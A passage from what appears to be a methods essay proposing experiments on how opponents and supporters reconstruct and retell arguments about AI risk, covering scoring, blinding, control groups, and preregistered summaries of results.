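2. Before seeing this text, an opponent writes down the author's argument as they understand it, given only the author's name and conclusion.
3. The opponent reads the text, does an unrelated task, and writes the argument again from memory.
4. The author scores both reconstructions with the codebook and says whether each is a fair summary.
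5. The opponent states how likely they find the conclusion before and after reading the text.

Suppose opponents' reconstructions average 40% fidelity before they read the text and 80% afterwards. Then they can understand the argument but had known only a poor version of it. If the average rises only to 45%, the main problem is how they read or remember the argument, which better journalism wouldn't solve.

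The author's supporters should take the same test. If their first attempts average 43%, the opponents' 40% reflects how little most people remember of anyone's exact argument. With 30 opponents, 30 supporters and a standard deviation of 20 points, the comparison could reliably detect a gap of about 15 points. Differences between authors would make the comparison less precise.

Authors may mark an opponent's work harshly, so they shouldn't know who wrote each reconstruction, and independent coders should also score every one. At step 3, a random half of the opponents should read an unrelated text instead, to show how much their second attempts and their opinions would change without reading the argument. If reading the argument greatly improves the reconstructions but doesn't change opinions, correcting misunderstandings may make the debate fairer without bringing the two sides closer together.

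### Drift and the quality of an argument

None of these tests shows whether an argument is sound, because people can repeat an argument with a false premise accurately through ten retellings or distort a sound argument in the first.

A distorted version may be better than its source. Nothing in the risk text supports its 90% figure, so a reteller who writes that the checks "may well" miss the problem is less faithful to the source but makes a claim that is easier to defend. Retellers can also leave out a false premise or correct a mistake. But deciding whether a premise is true requires evidence about AI, which a drift study doesn't collect.

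Either camp could misuse a one-sided result. A skeptic might conclude that fear of AI is a product of exaggeration if only risk arguments become stronger as people repeat them, and a risk advocate might conclude that skeptics have no reasons for their view if only skeptical arguments lose premises. Both would be judging the original arguments by how other people changed them.

Before collecting data, the researcher can write a short public summary for each possible result and ask advocates on both sides to check it. One summary might read: "People who retold these warnings made them stronger. The study did not test whether the warnings were correct." Registering these summaries in advance makes it harder for the researcher to favour one side after seeing the data, though it won't stop people from quoting the result selectively.
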